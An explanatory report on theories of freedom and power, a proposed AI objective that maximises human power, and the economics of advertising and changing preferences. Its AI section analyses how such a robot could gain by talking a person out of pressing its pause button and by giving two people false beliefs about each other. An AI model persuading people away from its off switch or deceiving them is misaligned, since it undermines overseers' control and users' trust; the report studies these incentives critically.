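In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued with Bishop John Bramhall about whether a shut door takes away a man's freedom to play tennis. Hobbes thought the door was no obstacle until the man wanted to play. On this view, locking a door doesn't reduce a person's freedom if she doesn't want to go through it.

Isaiah Berlin once held a similar view, treating freedom in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. He took this back in his 1969 introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, because it implied that people could become free by giving up whatever desires they couldn't satisfy. On that definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed. Berlin mentioned the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, a former slave who claimed to be freer than his master.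 A slave might well find peace of mind by giving up desires, but Berlin thought this differed from political freedom.

In *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, Braham (2004) defines success as getting what one wants, freedom as not being prevented from doing or having something, and power as the ability to force an outcome. A contented slave whose preferences always match his master's always succeeds, though he may have no power at all.

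Berlin's revised view was that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to her, how open they are, and how important they are in her life. The last condition can make freedom depend on her wants again. If importance depends on the daughter's own plans, her father can make law school unimportant by changing those plans, and closing that door then reduces her freedom only a little.

Philip Pettit extended Berlin's argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). He agreed that a prisoner can't free himself by coming to like prison. But suppose a person's doors are open only because she has ingratiated herself with someone who could shut them. If open doors were all that mattered, she could gain freedom by flattery, and Pettit found this as implausible as gaining it by giving up desires. He concluded that a person is free only if her doors are open regardless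 of a doorkeeper's goodwill.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is the absence of prevention, reply that a person who has to flatter the doorkeeper has lost some combinations of actions. She can go through the door, but not without flattering him.

POWER can give either result, depending on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose A keeps all three doors in the corridor unlocked if B flatters him, and otherwise leaves only one unlocked. Assume that rewards are independent and uniform, and that flattering him doesn't reduce her reward. If the outcomes are just the three rooms, her POWER is 3/4, the same as if A had no keys. If we also distinguish outcomes by whether she flattered A, there are six, and she can reach four. Her POWER is then 4/5, compared with 6/7 if she could reach all six. This second description captures Carter and Kramer's loss but not all of Pettit's.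 If A is so good-natured that he never locks a door on anyone, B scores 6/7, but Pettit would still say that she depends on his goodwill.

### Counting options

A measure can avoid Berlin's problem by ignoring what people want. Berlin wrote that people struggling against their chains need not know how they will use their freedom, and Braham quotes this to support the idea that freedom has value apart from any particular thing it lets people do. But it is hard to measure how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how good the options are.

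In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three conditions on such a ranking:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If someone adds the same new option to two sets, the one that offered more freedom still does, and if they were equal they remain equal.

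Together, these modest-sounding conditions imply that the set with more options always offers more freedom, whatever the options are. Being able to study only law offers as much freedom as being able to study only medicine. If we add teaching to both, they still offer equal freedom. By swapping one option at a time in this way, we can show that any two sets of the same size are equal. Two options offer more freedom than one, and adding a further option to both sides shows that three offer more than two, and so on.

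Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive", and one of their examples shows the flaw in the third condition. A traveller who can only take a train has no choice, and neither does one who can only take a blue car. If each is also offered a red car, the first can choose between a train and a car, while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom only by counting options, because their value matters too. Counting alone implies that a woman choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome has as much freedom as one choosing among three she considers good, excellent and superb. Sen found this odd and thought that judgments about freedom must take some account of what people have reason to prefer.

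When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so it ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. POWER also ranks corridors by their number of doors if the rooms' rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The best of n rooms then has an average reward of n/(n + 1), which increases with n. So in these simple cases, averaging over goals gives the same ranking as counting the doors.

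### Averaging over possible preferences

Answering Sen's objection seems to require preferences of some kind, but they needn't be the person's own. In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested judging a range of choice by the preferences a reasonable person might have. An option adds to the range only if some reasonable person could choose it. A fourth door into a flooded cellar would therefore add nothing to B's range, while a door into a library would add something even if she never reads.

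The economist David Kreps had already worked out the mathematics of a related idea in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. Someone booking a restaurant for next week, for example, might prefer one that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak, though she will order a single dish. If she already knew which dish she would want, a menu with both would be no better for her than a menu with only that dish.

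Kreps proved that choices of this sort, under certain conditions, look as if the person is "uncertain about future tastes". For each taste she might have, she finds the best option in the set, and she adds up the results:

$$V(M) = \sum_{s}\,\max_{x \in M} U(x,s)$$

Here M is the set of options, s is one of the tastes she might have, and U(x,s) is the value of option x to her if she has that taste. Her choices don't separately reveal how likely she thinks each taste is, because those probabilities can be absorbed into U.

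In 1995, Kenneth Arrow proposed using Kreps's model as an account of freedom. Klaus Nehring developed the connection in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, which gives conditions under which a person ranks sets of options by the expected value of the best option in each. In Nehring's account, a person may like larger sets because she is unsure of her future preferences or because she values freedom of choice for itself.

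POWER has the same form, with possible reward functions in place of Kreps's tastes and the agent's available courses of action in place of his set of options. The rescaling for discounting doesn't change this. The resemblance doesn't establish that one idea came from the other. The related work in economics that Turner and colleagues mention is turnpike theory, which studies how wealth accumulates along the best paths.

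An average of this kind can avoid both objections to counting. If the blue car and the red car have the same reward under every possible goal, and the train's reward is independent of theirs, the two cars together score 1/2, while a car and a train together score 2/3. If the flooded cellar has a low reward under nearly every possible goal, a door into it hardly raises B's score.

But someone has to choose the weights. One way to avoid the choice is to count one set as offering more freedom than another only if it does at least as well under every possible preference. Foster discusses this approach alongside Arrow's in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*. The approach leaves many sets unranked. If some people might prefer law and others medicine, for example, it doesn't rank a student's freedom with a place at law school above or below their freedom with a place at medical school.

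In Kreps's model, the weights reflect the person's own uncertainty, so an influencer can change them. Suppose B thinks she is equally likely to want each of the three rooms tomorrow, and that the room she wants will be worth 1 to her and the others nothing. The set of rooms is then worth 1 to her with every door open, and 1/3 with only the third door open. If A convinces her that she will certainly want the third room, he can lock the other two doors and the set will still be worth 1 to her. A researcher can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, as Turner and colleagues do, but then the value won't change when A changes what B wants. Averaging measures the value of options better than counting does, but it faces the same dilemma.

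### The dispute over voting power

Researchers who measure power in committees have had a similar argument. A *power index* measures how much influence the voting rules give each member. A member's Banzhaf index, for example, is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's own vote decides the result. If a law needs the consent of a national government and at least one of two provinces, the government scores 3/4 and each province scores 1/4.

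Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén argued that the provinces have almost no power. The government can offer one province a tiny share of the benefits and, if that province refuses, make a deal with the other. A province that cares only about its share will accept, since a little is better than nothing, so it would never use its deciding vote to say no.

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, answer that this confuses not wanting to do something with being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He hates Wagner and always reads, but he is still able to watch the opera. Similarly, the United States Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything. Braham and Holler conclude that a measure of someone's power must exclude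 that person's preferences about the outcomes. Power depends on the actions the rules make available and what those actions bring about. This is close to the dispositional view that Turner and colleagues adopt.

In their reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) agree that power is not the satisfaction a person gets from an outcome. They object to an earlier index by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues because it treats average satisfaction as power. (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2014) later defended that index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*.) Napel and Widgrén's main argument is that other people respond to what a person wants, and their responses affect her options. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money, for instance, depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and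 machine parts.

This is a problem for POWER as people usually calculate it. Suppose a guard finds out which room B most wants and locks that door. B can still enter the other two rooms, so a researcher who looks at the corridor will calculate a POWER of 2/3. That figure assumes that the guard would lock the same door whatever B wanted, but if she had wanted a different room, the guard would have locked that one instead. B can therefore get only her second choice, and the second best of three uniform draws averages 1/2.

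We can make this correction without weighting options by B's actual goal. For each possible goal, we ask what would happen if she had it and the guard responded, and then average as before. The average is 1/2 whichever goal she actually has. Napel and Widgrén would go further and give more weight to situations that are more likely to arise, given what everyone involved can be expected to want. If those expectations follow B's actual wants, an influencer can change her score by changing what she wants.

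The two sides also disagree about phobias, which matters for whether a measure that excludes preferences could ever detect a change in them. Braham and Holler allow that a severe phobia may make a person unable to choose an action, and they then remove that action from the list of those available to her. Napel and Widgrén reply that strong aversion shades gradually into phobia, so there is no good place to draw the line. They quote David Hume, who said that fear of the magistrate restrained an armed enemy as securely as chains would.

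Suppose A teaches B to dislike the third room more and more. On Braham and Holler's approach, B's POWER stays at 3/4 while the dislike grows, and drops to 2/3 once she can't bring herself to go in. Such a measure can therefore register an extreme change in what someone wants, but only by treating it as a lost option, just as it would if A had locked the door.

### Weighting by earlier or considered preferences

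The dilemma covers every case in the sense that any measure either uses a person's present wants or doesn't. But a measure that doesn't use them could still use wants she had at another time or would have under other conditions. One proposal is to judge B's situation by the goal she had before A influenced her.

Take the version of the corridor in which B's original goal gives the rooms values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. A can persuade her to value the third room at 1, lock the first two doors, or do both:

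| What A does | Open doors | Best open room, by her present goal | Best open room, by her original goal | Room she enters, by her original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Persuades her | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Locks two doors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Does both | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If we score her rooms by her original goal, A can't raise her score by persuading her. But persuasion doesn't lower her score either, because the door to the best room is still open and that room is still worth 0.9 by her original goal. Her score falls only if we look at the room she actually enters, and then we are measuring success in Braham's sense, judged by a goal she no longer has.

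It also treats every change of mind as a loss if the person acts on it. A pupil who planned to study history but chooses chemistry, after a good teacher has shown her what it is like, does badly by her original goal. It is often unclear which goal is the original one. The father has been shaping his daughter's view of lawyers since before she had any view of her own. Using what she wanted at ten would include everything he had taught her by then, while using what she would have wanted with a different upbringing would require us to specify that upbringing.

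Another proposal is to measure freedom by the wants a person would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the idea with a driver who turns towards a tobacconist's because he craves cigarettes, though he would rather be rid of the craving. On one view he is free because nobody is stopping him from turning the other way, but on another he is unfree because the craving controls him. A measure based on reflection would give little weight to the road to the tobacconist's, however strongly he wants to take it.

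This deals well with cravings that a person already regrets, but an influencer may also have changed what she would endorse, as with manipulation and adaptive preferences. Under a test that the philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991, a desire is her own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted that process had she paid attention to it. The test could distinguish the chemistry teacher from the father if the daughter would have objected on learning how the father had influenced her.

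But to find out whether her judgment of the process is independent of him, we need to know what she would have thought if he had influenced her less, or if she had also heard from people who admired lawyers. The answer could depend on which alternative we choose.

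## An AI objective built on human power, and what it does with goals and beliefs

When someone builds an AI system to maximise a measure of power, it matters whether the measure reflects what people actually want. Heitzig and Potham proposed such a system in the summer of 2025 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and in 2026 they derived its formulas from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The system, which they call the robot, tries to bring about situations in which people have more power, and gets no reward for completing tasks. It scores people's power without using any information about what they want.

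### Scoring a person's power

In the 2026 version, a goal g is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The robot first estimates how well she could attain each possible goal from the present state s:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the world has ended outside } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

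Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount rate. C is therefore the chance that she attains the goal, with a deduction for delay. To work out this chance, the robot uses a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, mistakes included. It then combines the figures for all possible goals into her individual power, in bits:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = 2$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can reach each of four goals with a chance of 1/2. She would also score 1 bit if these chances weren't squared, but squaring them lowers her score to 0.

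Heitzig and Potham derive from their axioms that ζ must be greater than 1, and they choose 2 for its symmetry. If we ignore the discount and B can enter any of the three rooms in the corridor, she has 1.58 bits of power, the same as her empowerment. If chance alone decides which room she enters, each goal has a 1/3 chance of being met, the squares of these chances add up to 1/3, and she has −1.58 bits. If she will end up in the third room whatever she does, she has 0 bits.

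The robot then combines the scores of different people, giving most weight to those with the least power. With the 2025 settings, if the robot takes away one person's last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already had such a choice can make up for the loss. The robot maximises "softly", favouring actions with better scores but not always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those aspects to very bad values.

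### Why the robot ignores actual goals

Many AI researchers propose that an AI system learn what its user wants. In an *assistance game*, for example, the system starts out unsure of a person's goal and infers it from what she does. Heitzig and Potham avoid this approach because people's goals change and different goals can explain the same behaviour, so watching someone may never reveal which goal she has. A system that acts on a wrong guess could do harm. Their working hypothesis is that a robot that makes no such guesses can be safe and useful.

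A 2025 experiment tested the objective's usefulness in a small simulated grid with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that she couldn't open. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It first learned how she would try to reach each square, then learned by trial and error which of its own actions raised her power.

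In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside so that she could get through. If it had stayed in the doorway, she could not have reached any more squares than before.

The experiment shows that, in one simple layout, a robot can help someone without knowing her goal. But it tested only whether the robot would open up options, and nothing in the grid allowed the robot to change what she wanted.

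### Changing what a person wants

If the robot talks B into wanting the third room, her score stays the same, as it does under POWER. The robot therefore neither gains nor loses by persuading her.

The robot is equally likely to take two actions with equal scores. Suppose it can describe a medical course to the student either neutrally or in a way that also makes her despise lawyers. If both descriptions leave her equally able to pursue every possible goal, the robot is as likely to choose one as the other.

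In the 2025 version, the robot even plans as if people's goals were picked at random again at every step, with every goal equally likely, so it doesn't expect persuasion to affect what anyone does next. If the student stops wanting to be a lawyer and misses the entrance exam, her power falls, but the robot could not have predicted this from her change of mind.

The formulas also leave out what people gain by persuading one another. Under POWER, A's score rose once he could decide which door B took. Heitzig and Potham's robot would estimate A's chance of getting B into the third room by averaging her behaviour over all the goals she might have, regardless of what A had said to her. If he influences her only by changing her goal, neither his score nor hers changes. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to influence other people's goal attainment and power, and they call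 for research on it.

The robot would gain in some situations by changing someone's goal. One of the paper's examples involves a pause button. A person has y bits of power while the robot is helping her and only x bits while it is paused. Being able to use the button adds 1 bit in either case. The robot assumes a fixed chance that she will press the button, and leaves the button working unless that chance, or the power she loses while the robot is paused, is too large.

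But suppose the robot could talk her out of ever wanting to press the button. She would keep the one bit of power she gets from having the button, and her power would stay at y + 1 instead of sometimes dropping to x + 1. The objective then favours persuading her, as long as the robot's model of people includes the effect of what it says. The 2026 version allows such a model, because people's behaviour can depend on what the robot did earlier.

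The robot can also have good reasons to influence people. It gains if they make fewer mistakes, so Heitzig and Potham expect it to teach useful skills. The chemistry teacher's lessons would raise her pupil's score by adding to what he can do, whether or not he came to love the subject.

### False beliefs that raise the score

Beliefs affect the score because they affect whether people's plans work. This often gives the robot a reason to be honest. Suppose the robot has two buttons, and a person may want it to do either of two tasks. If the robot commits to a different task for each button and labels the buttons, she can get whichever task she wants, and her power is 1 bit. If the buttons work but have no labels, she has to guess, so each goal has a 1/2 chance of success and her power is −1 bit.

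But when two people have to coordinate, the robot may do better by misleading them. In Heitzig and Potham's example, each person has one goal and can either cooperate or defect. They could be two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends, where cooperating means giving way and defecting means pressing on. Each driver does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

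The robot decides what each person will believe about the other. The probabilities below come from Heitzig and Potham. The combined scores are this report's calculations, using the 2026 group formula and the 2025 inequality setting.

| What the two people expect | What they do | Chances of success | Combined score, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, that one will defect and the other cooperate | One defects, one cooperates | 1 and 1/3 | −3.3 |
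| Wrongly, that the other will defect | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | −1.8 |
| Wrongly, that the other will cooperate | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | −6.2 |

The robot gets the best score by making each person believe the other will defect, so that both cooperate. It can't get this result honestly, because anyone who knew the other was going to cooperate would defect. The lie also leaves one of them worse off, since the person who would have defected succeeds three times in four instead of every time.

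Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether it is a fault that the robot could deceive people. They point out that it would do so only where this raised people's total power, and that the increase might justify the deception. For designers who disagree, they suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts.

In the example, a large enough penalty would stop the lie, but the penalty covers only beliefs about what other people will do. The father could still tell his daughter that the law school has closed, and the robot could repeat it if that were useful for its objective. The penalty also treats the robot's predictions as the truth, so a person who understands her neighbour better than the robot does would count as misinformed.

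### Letting the robot estimate people's goals

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise between their robot and one that learns what people want. The robot would start out ignorant of people's actual goals, then estimate them and keep updating the estimate. It would average people's squared chances of achieving each possible goal, rather than adding them up, and give more weight to goals that people probably have.

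This would make the robot more useful, but would also give it a reason to change what people want. This report's own example has three goals. People can attain the first with probability 1 and each of the other two with probability 0.5. The squares of these probabilities are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and their average, with equal weights, is 0.5.

Suppose the robot persuades people to care mostly about the easy goal, and its estimate moves to 0.8 for that goal and 0.1 for each of the others. The average is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.85, although no option has changed. To get the same result without persuading anyone, with equal weights, the robot would have to raise the chance of attaining each hard goal from 0.5 to 0.88. After persuading people, it could make both hard goals impossible and still score 0.8.

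Inspiring people has the opposite effect. If a teacher makes her pupils love one of the hard goals, so that it has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.325, so the robot would do better to discourage the pupils.

The figure can also rise without persuasion. If people give up on the hard goals because they are hard, as Elster's fox gave up on the grapes, the robot will observe them pursuing the easy goal and update its estimate in the same way.

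Whether the robot would try to exploit this depends on how it plans. If it judges each future situation by the estimate it expects to have by then, it has a reason to make people's goals easier. If it judges every plan by its present estimate, it no longer has that reason, but each time it updates the estimate, it accepts whatever changes its influence has already caused. Heitzig and Potham don't specify which method the robot should use.

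Keeping the original, unweighted sum avoids the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a separate goal. If a designer lists ten medical specialties but only one kind of lawyer, a student who can attain all eleven has 3.46 bits. Closing law school to her lowers that by 0.14 bits, while closing medical school lowers it to zero. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list could distort the measure, and suggest treating every state of the world as a goal. The result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world.

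### Other empowerment-based assistants

Other researchers have built assistants that increase a user's control over the world without inferring her goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. They generated 400 small grids, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and boxes that could block their way. They compared the bystander's control under this assistant with the bystander's control under one that acted at random.

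An assistant that maximised the user's control reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and acted on it did so in 49% to 96%. The gap was largest, 27% against 96%, when the assistant could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

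Ignoring goals also caused problems. In one layout, the assistant that maximised control moved onto the square the bystander was trying to reach and stayed there.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's control to the assistant's objective, which is closer to Heitzig and Potham's approach of counting everyone. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

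Yang and colleagues' measure differs from empowerment defined as channel capacity because it uses the actions people actually take instead of the spread of actions that would give the highest score. Persuasion therefore does change B's score. She has 1.58 bits if she is equally likely to choose any of the three rooms, and 0 if A talks her into always choosing the third. But she would also have 0 if she had made up her own mind. An assistant able to affect her choices would maximize her score by keeping her undecided. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments, because the simulated people follow fixed rules.

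*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found severe potential for disempowerment in only a small percentage of them, but thousands of potentially disempowering conversations still happened every day. It calls for assistants that support people's empowerment and suggests that they occasionally check in with users. Heitzig and Potham want tests with real people and independent attempts to find faults in their approach. Because real users can change their minds, a test of their robot would need to let it talk to people and record what they wanted as well as what they could do.

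A more basic criticism is that no one knows how to define empowerment for people whose goals can be changed. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on AI alignment, argues that we ordinarily call someone manipulated when her action comes from another person's will instead of her own. This treats her will as uncaused. But everyone's desires have causes, and a capable AI system would know this. The post therefore gives reason to doubt that such a system could use the ordinary idea to work out which influences to avoid.

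The post discusses several attempts to get round the problem. In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed empowerment as an aim for AI. He recognised that human desires can be manipulated, but thought that powerful AI systems would have to solve this problem anyway. The post argues in response that a system with a fixed goal only has to protect that goal, whereas people are still working out what they want. In 2024, Max Harms suggested that a system should be penalised for any change it causes in a person's values, but admitted that this would discourage it even from discussing the history of philosophy.

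One commenter was more hopeful, and thought there may be a natural way to define non-manipulation that nobody has found yet. The commenter argued that an intelligent system probably solves a large problem by dividing it into parts, and that the processes working on those parts must somehow avoid overwriting each other's goals. The post's author doubted that human minds work on separate parts in this way.

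The post also considers an AI system with no preference about what people end up wanting, which is close to Heitzig and Potham's robot. It presents the idea as attractive but objects that a system can't explain anything difficult without trying to make people understand it, and that what people believe affects what they want. The example of the labelled buttons shows that the robot can have a reason to inform someone without caring which task she then chooses. But when a father shows his daughter figures on lawyers' working hours, he may change her beliefs and her ambitions together. If the robot showed her the same figures, its objective would count only how they affected her chances of attaining each possible goal.

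## Welfare when producers shape what consumers want

A robot that scored people's power by the goals they probably have would gain by steering them towards easy goals. A company similarly gains if it can make people want what it already sells. This is awkward for economists, who usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. They call preferences *endogenous* if the economy being judged has produced or changed them. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares such preferences to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it is supposed to measure. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held so firmly to the assumption that preferences are fixed.

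Suppose a woman has ten wants and can satisfy eight of them. A company gives her two new wants and sells her the products that satisfy them. She now satisfies ten wants, but there are still two she can't satisfy. The company has made her better off if satisfying a want is good in itself, but she is only as well off as before if it is good only because it ends the discomfort of going without.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

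J. K. Galbraith thought that much of the production in rich countries was like this. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants they satisfy.
2. As a society gets richer, production increasingly creates the wants that it satisfies.
3. If production creates a want, the urgency of that want can't justify the production.

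It follows that we can't assume people in a rich society are better off when it produces more. Galbraith thought their welfare might be the same at a higher level of production as at a lower one, with more wants created and more wants satisfied. He did not claim that they are worse off.

Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants. People come to want what they see their neighbours have, which takes no effort from anyone, and companies create wants through advertising. A later edition of the book puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it was spent on creating wants.

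To defend the claim about justification, he imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to find the man shirts and chamber pots. But if he bred the demons himself, and satisfying his passions makes them work harder, he might do better with fewer demons than with more goods.

Galbraith did not object to luxuries such as silk shirts. He thought a society could have good reason to satisfy wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, as long as the process of satisfying them did not create them. Econlib, an economics website, notes that many readers liked the book because they took it for an attack on showy consumption.

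He also argued that a want can't be very urgent if advertising can produce it, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This is less convincing, because a child who has always been short-sighted may not know that other people see better, but she still needs glasses even if she learns about them from an advertisement.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek (1961), an economist who defended free markets, agreed in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* that production creates wants, and thought it created nearly all of them. He argued that people left to themselves would probably want only food, shelter and sex, and that they learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, so if a want were worthless because production had created it, novels would be worthless, and so would the work of teachers who give children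 a taste for poetry.

Hayek also thought Galbraith had blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Each producer tries to shape what people want, but so do its competitors, and consumers learn from one another. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, although he offered no measurements.

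The example of literature shows that a want can be worth satisfying even though production created it. But it doesn't show that satisfying such a want makes people better off, which is the inference Galbraith wanted to block. We value novels for what they do for readers, who may laugh or come to understand other people better. A cigarette company also creates a want and then satisfies it. To explain why the novelist has done people more good, we have to point to something other than the fact that people want both products.

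Hayek's point about competition is strongest where many people are trying to influence the same person. It is weaker for a daughter whose father is almost the only person who talks to her about lawyers.

### Judging a campaign by one set of tastes

An advertising campaign can change a buyer's tastes, so comparing her satisfaction before and after it would mean judging each by a different standard. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, avoid this by judging both situations by a single set of tastes, such as those she has after the campaign.

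In this report's own example, a company with no competitors makes a product at a cost of 2 per unit and sells it to one buyer. Before any advertising, she will buy x units if the price is 10 − x, so the total value of x units to her is 10x − x²/2, the area under her demand curve. The company makes the most profit by selling her 4 units at a price of 6. An advertising campaign raises the price per unit she is willing to pay by 2 at every quantity, and the company now makes the most profit by selling her 5 units at a price of 7.

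Her *surplus* is the value of what she buys minus what she pays for it. The table leaves out the cost of the campaign.

| | No campaign | Campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | 16 | 25 | +9 |
| Buyer's surplus, by her old tastes | 8 | 2.5 | −5.5 |
| Buyer's surplus, by her new tastes | 16 | 12.5 | −3.5 |
| Profit plus surplus, by her old tastes | 24 | 27.5 | +3.5 |
| Profit plus surplus, by her new tastes | 32 | 37.5 | +5.5 |

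The company will run the campaign if it costs less than 9. At a cost of 7, the campaign is profitable but wasteful by both her old tastes and her new ones. At a cost of 3, it is worthwhile by both. At a cost of 4.5, it is wasteful by her old tastes but worthwhile by her new ones.

The company gains more than the two of them gain together because 4 of its extra 9 is a transfer from her, as she now pays 1 more for each of the four units she was already buying. Their joint gain comes from the fifth unit, which is worth more to her than it costs to make.

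The same reasoning applies when a company can choose how much to advertise. For a small increase in advertising, judged by the tastes the buyer has at that point:

$$\text{change in total welfare} = \text{change in profit} - \text{units sold} \times \text{change in price}$$

A profit-maximizing company advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. If advertising raises the price, a little more at that point would reduce total welfare, so a little less would have been better.

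Dixit and Norman reached this conclusion for monopolies and for markets with several competing companies. They found that, in a wide range of realistic circumstances, a small amount of advertising is socially worthwhile only if it is profitable, but it can be profitable without being worthwhile. They also found that the market produces too much advertising, even if we accept the tastes it has created and count the profits as a benefit.

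Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. The analysis assumes that products were already going to the people who value them most after the advertising changes their tastes, which is usually false. Suppose Ann and Ben each buy two bottles of a drink. After a campaign that raises the price, Ann buys three and Ben buys one. If Ann now values her third bottle at 8 and Ben values a second at 5, moving a bottle from Ben to Ann creates a gain of 3, although total sales haven't changed.

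This is a gap in the argument from new tastes, but it doesn't help advertisers if we judge by old tastes. When everyone could buy the drink at the same price before the campaign, it already went to the people who valued it most at the time, so moving a bottle from Ben to Ann would count as a loss by those tastes.

Advertising can leave buyers worse off whether they are judged by their old tastes or their new ones. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes two groups who trade two goods, with a fixed total supply of each. The sellers use up part of their own stock on promotion, which makes the buyers want their good more and gets the sellers a better price. If the sellers end up consuming more of both goods, the buyers must have less of both, which is worse by either set of tastes. In one version, the buyers always pay as much as they are willing to, so trading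 is no better for them than not trading by their new tastes, and worse by their old ones.

### Advertising as something people consume

The anthology *The Economics of Advertising* reprints the exchange between Dixit, Norman and their critics, who also included Franklin Fisher and John McGowan. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993) takes a rival approach. Becker and Murphy assume that tastes never change. They treat an advertisement as another good that people consume, one that makes the product more enjoyable, as butter does with bread.

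If we describe the earlier example this way, the buyer can use the same preferences to compare four units without the advertisement and five units with it. Provided she doesn't mind the advertisement itself, her surplus rises from 8 to 12.5. Her gain of 4.5 and the company's gain of 9 add up to 13.5. Subtracting the campaign's cost of 7 leaves a net gain of 6.5, whereas the same campaign was wasteful when judged by either her old tastes or her new ones.

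But suppose the advertisement also makes her feel shabby, and this is as bad for her as losing 10, however many units she buys. She would still buy five units at a price of 7, but her surplus would be only 2.5, the figure we got by using her old tastes. If feeling shabby were as bad as losing 8, she would lose 3.5 in all, the same as when we used her new tastes. We can't tell from her purchases which of these descriptions is right. It would help to know whether people pay to see such advertisements, or only put up with them in return for free programmes.

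This approach at least makes explicit what economists have to assume about how a campaign directly affects people, but it leaves out Galbraith's question. If tastes never change, no one can have shaped them. The father's stories about lawyers become something his daughter consumed as a child that makes a legal career less enjoyable for her. This description may fit everything she does, but it treats his influence on her as no different from giving her butter. Recording B's goal as part of the state of the world had a similar effect on POWER.

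Becker had taken the idea further in 1977 with George Stigler. As von Weizsäcker reports, they proposed that everyone has the same preferences, and that economists should therefore explain differences in behaviour by differences in people's circumstances.

### Improvements that never lead back to the start

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and asks whether we can still speak of progress. His answer depends on a condition he calls "adaptive preferences". He uses the phrase more broadly than Elster, to mean that people tend to value their present situation more highly than they would from a different situation, whether or not their options have shrunk.

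The condition is that if someone used to one situation prefers another, she must still prefer it after getting used to it. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after she has moved there. Fixed tastes satisfy the condition automatically.

She might also prefer Berlin whenever she is used to Berlin, and Paris whenever she is used to Paris. The condition permits this, but we can't then use either set of tastes to decide which city is better for her. Von Weizsäcker suggests looking for a series of smaller changes, each of which she prefers at the time. If such a series leads from Berlin to Paris and none leads back, Paris is in a sense better.

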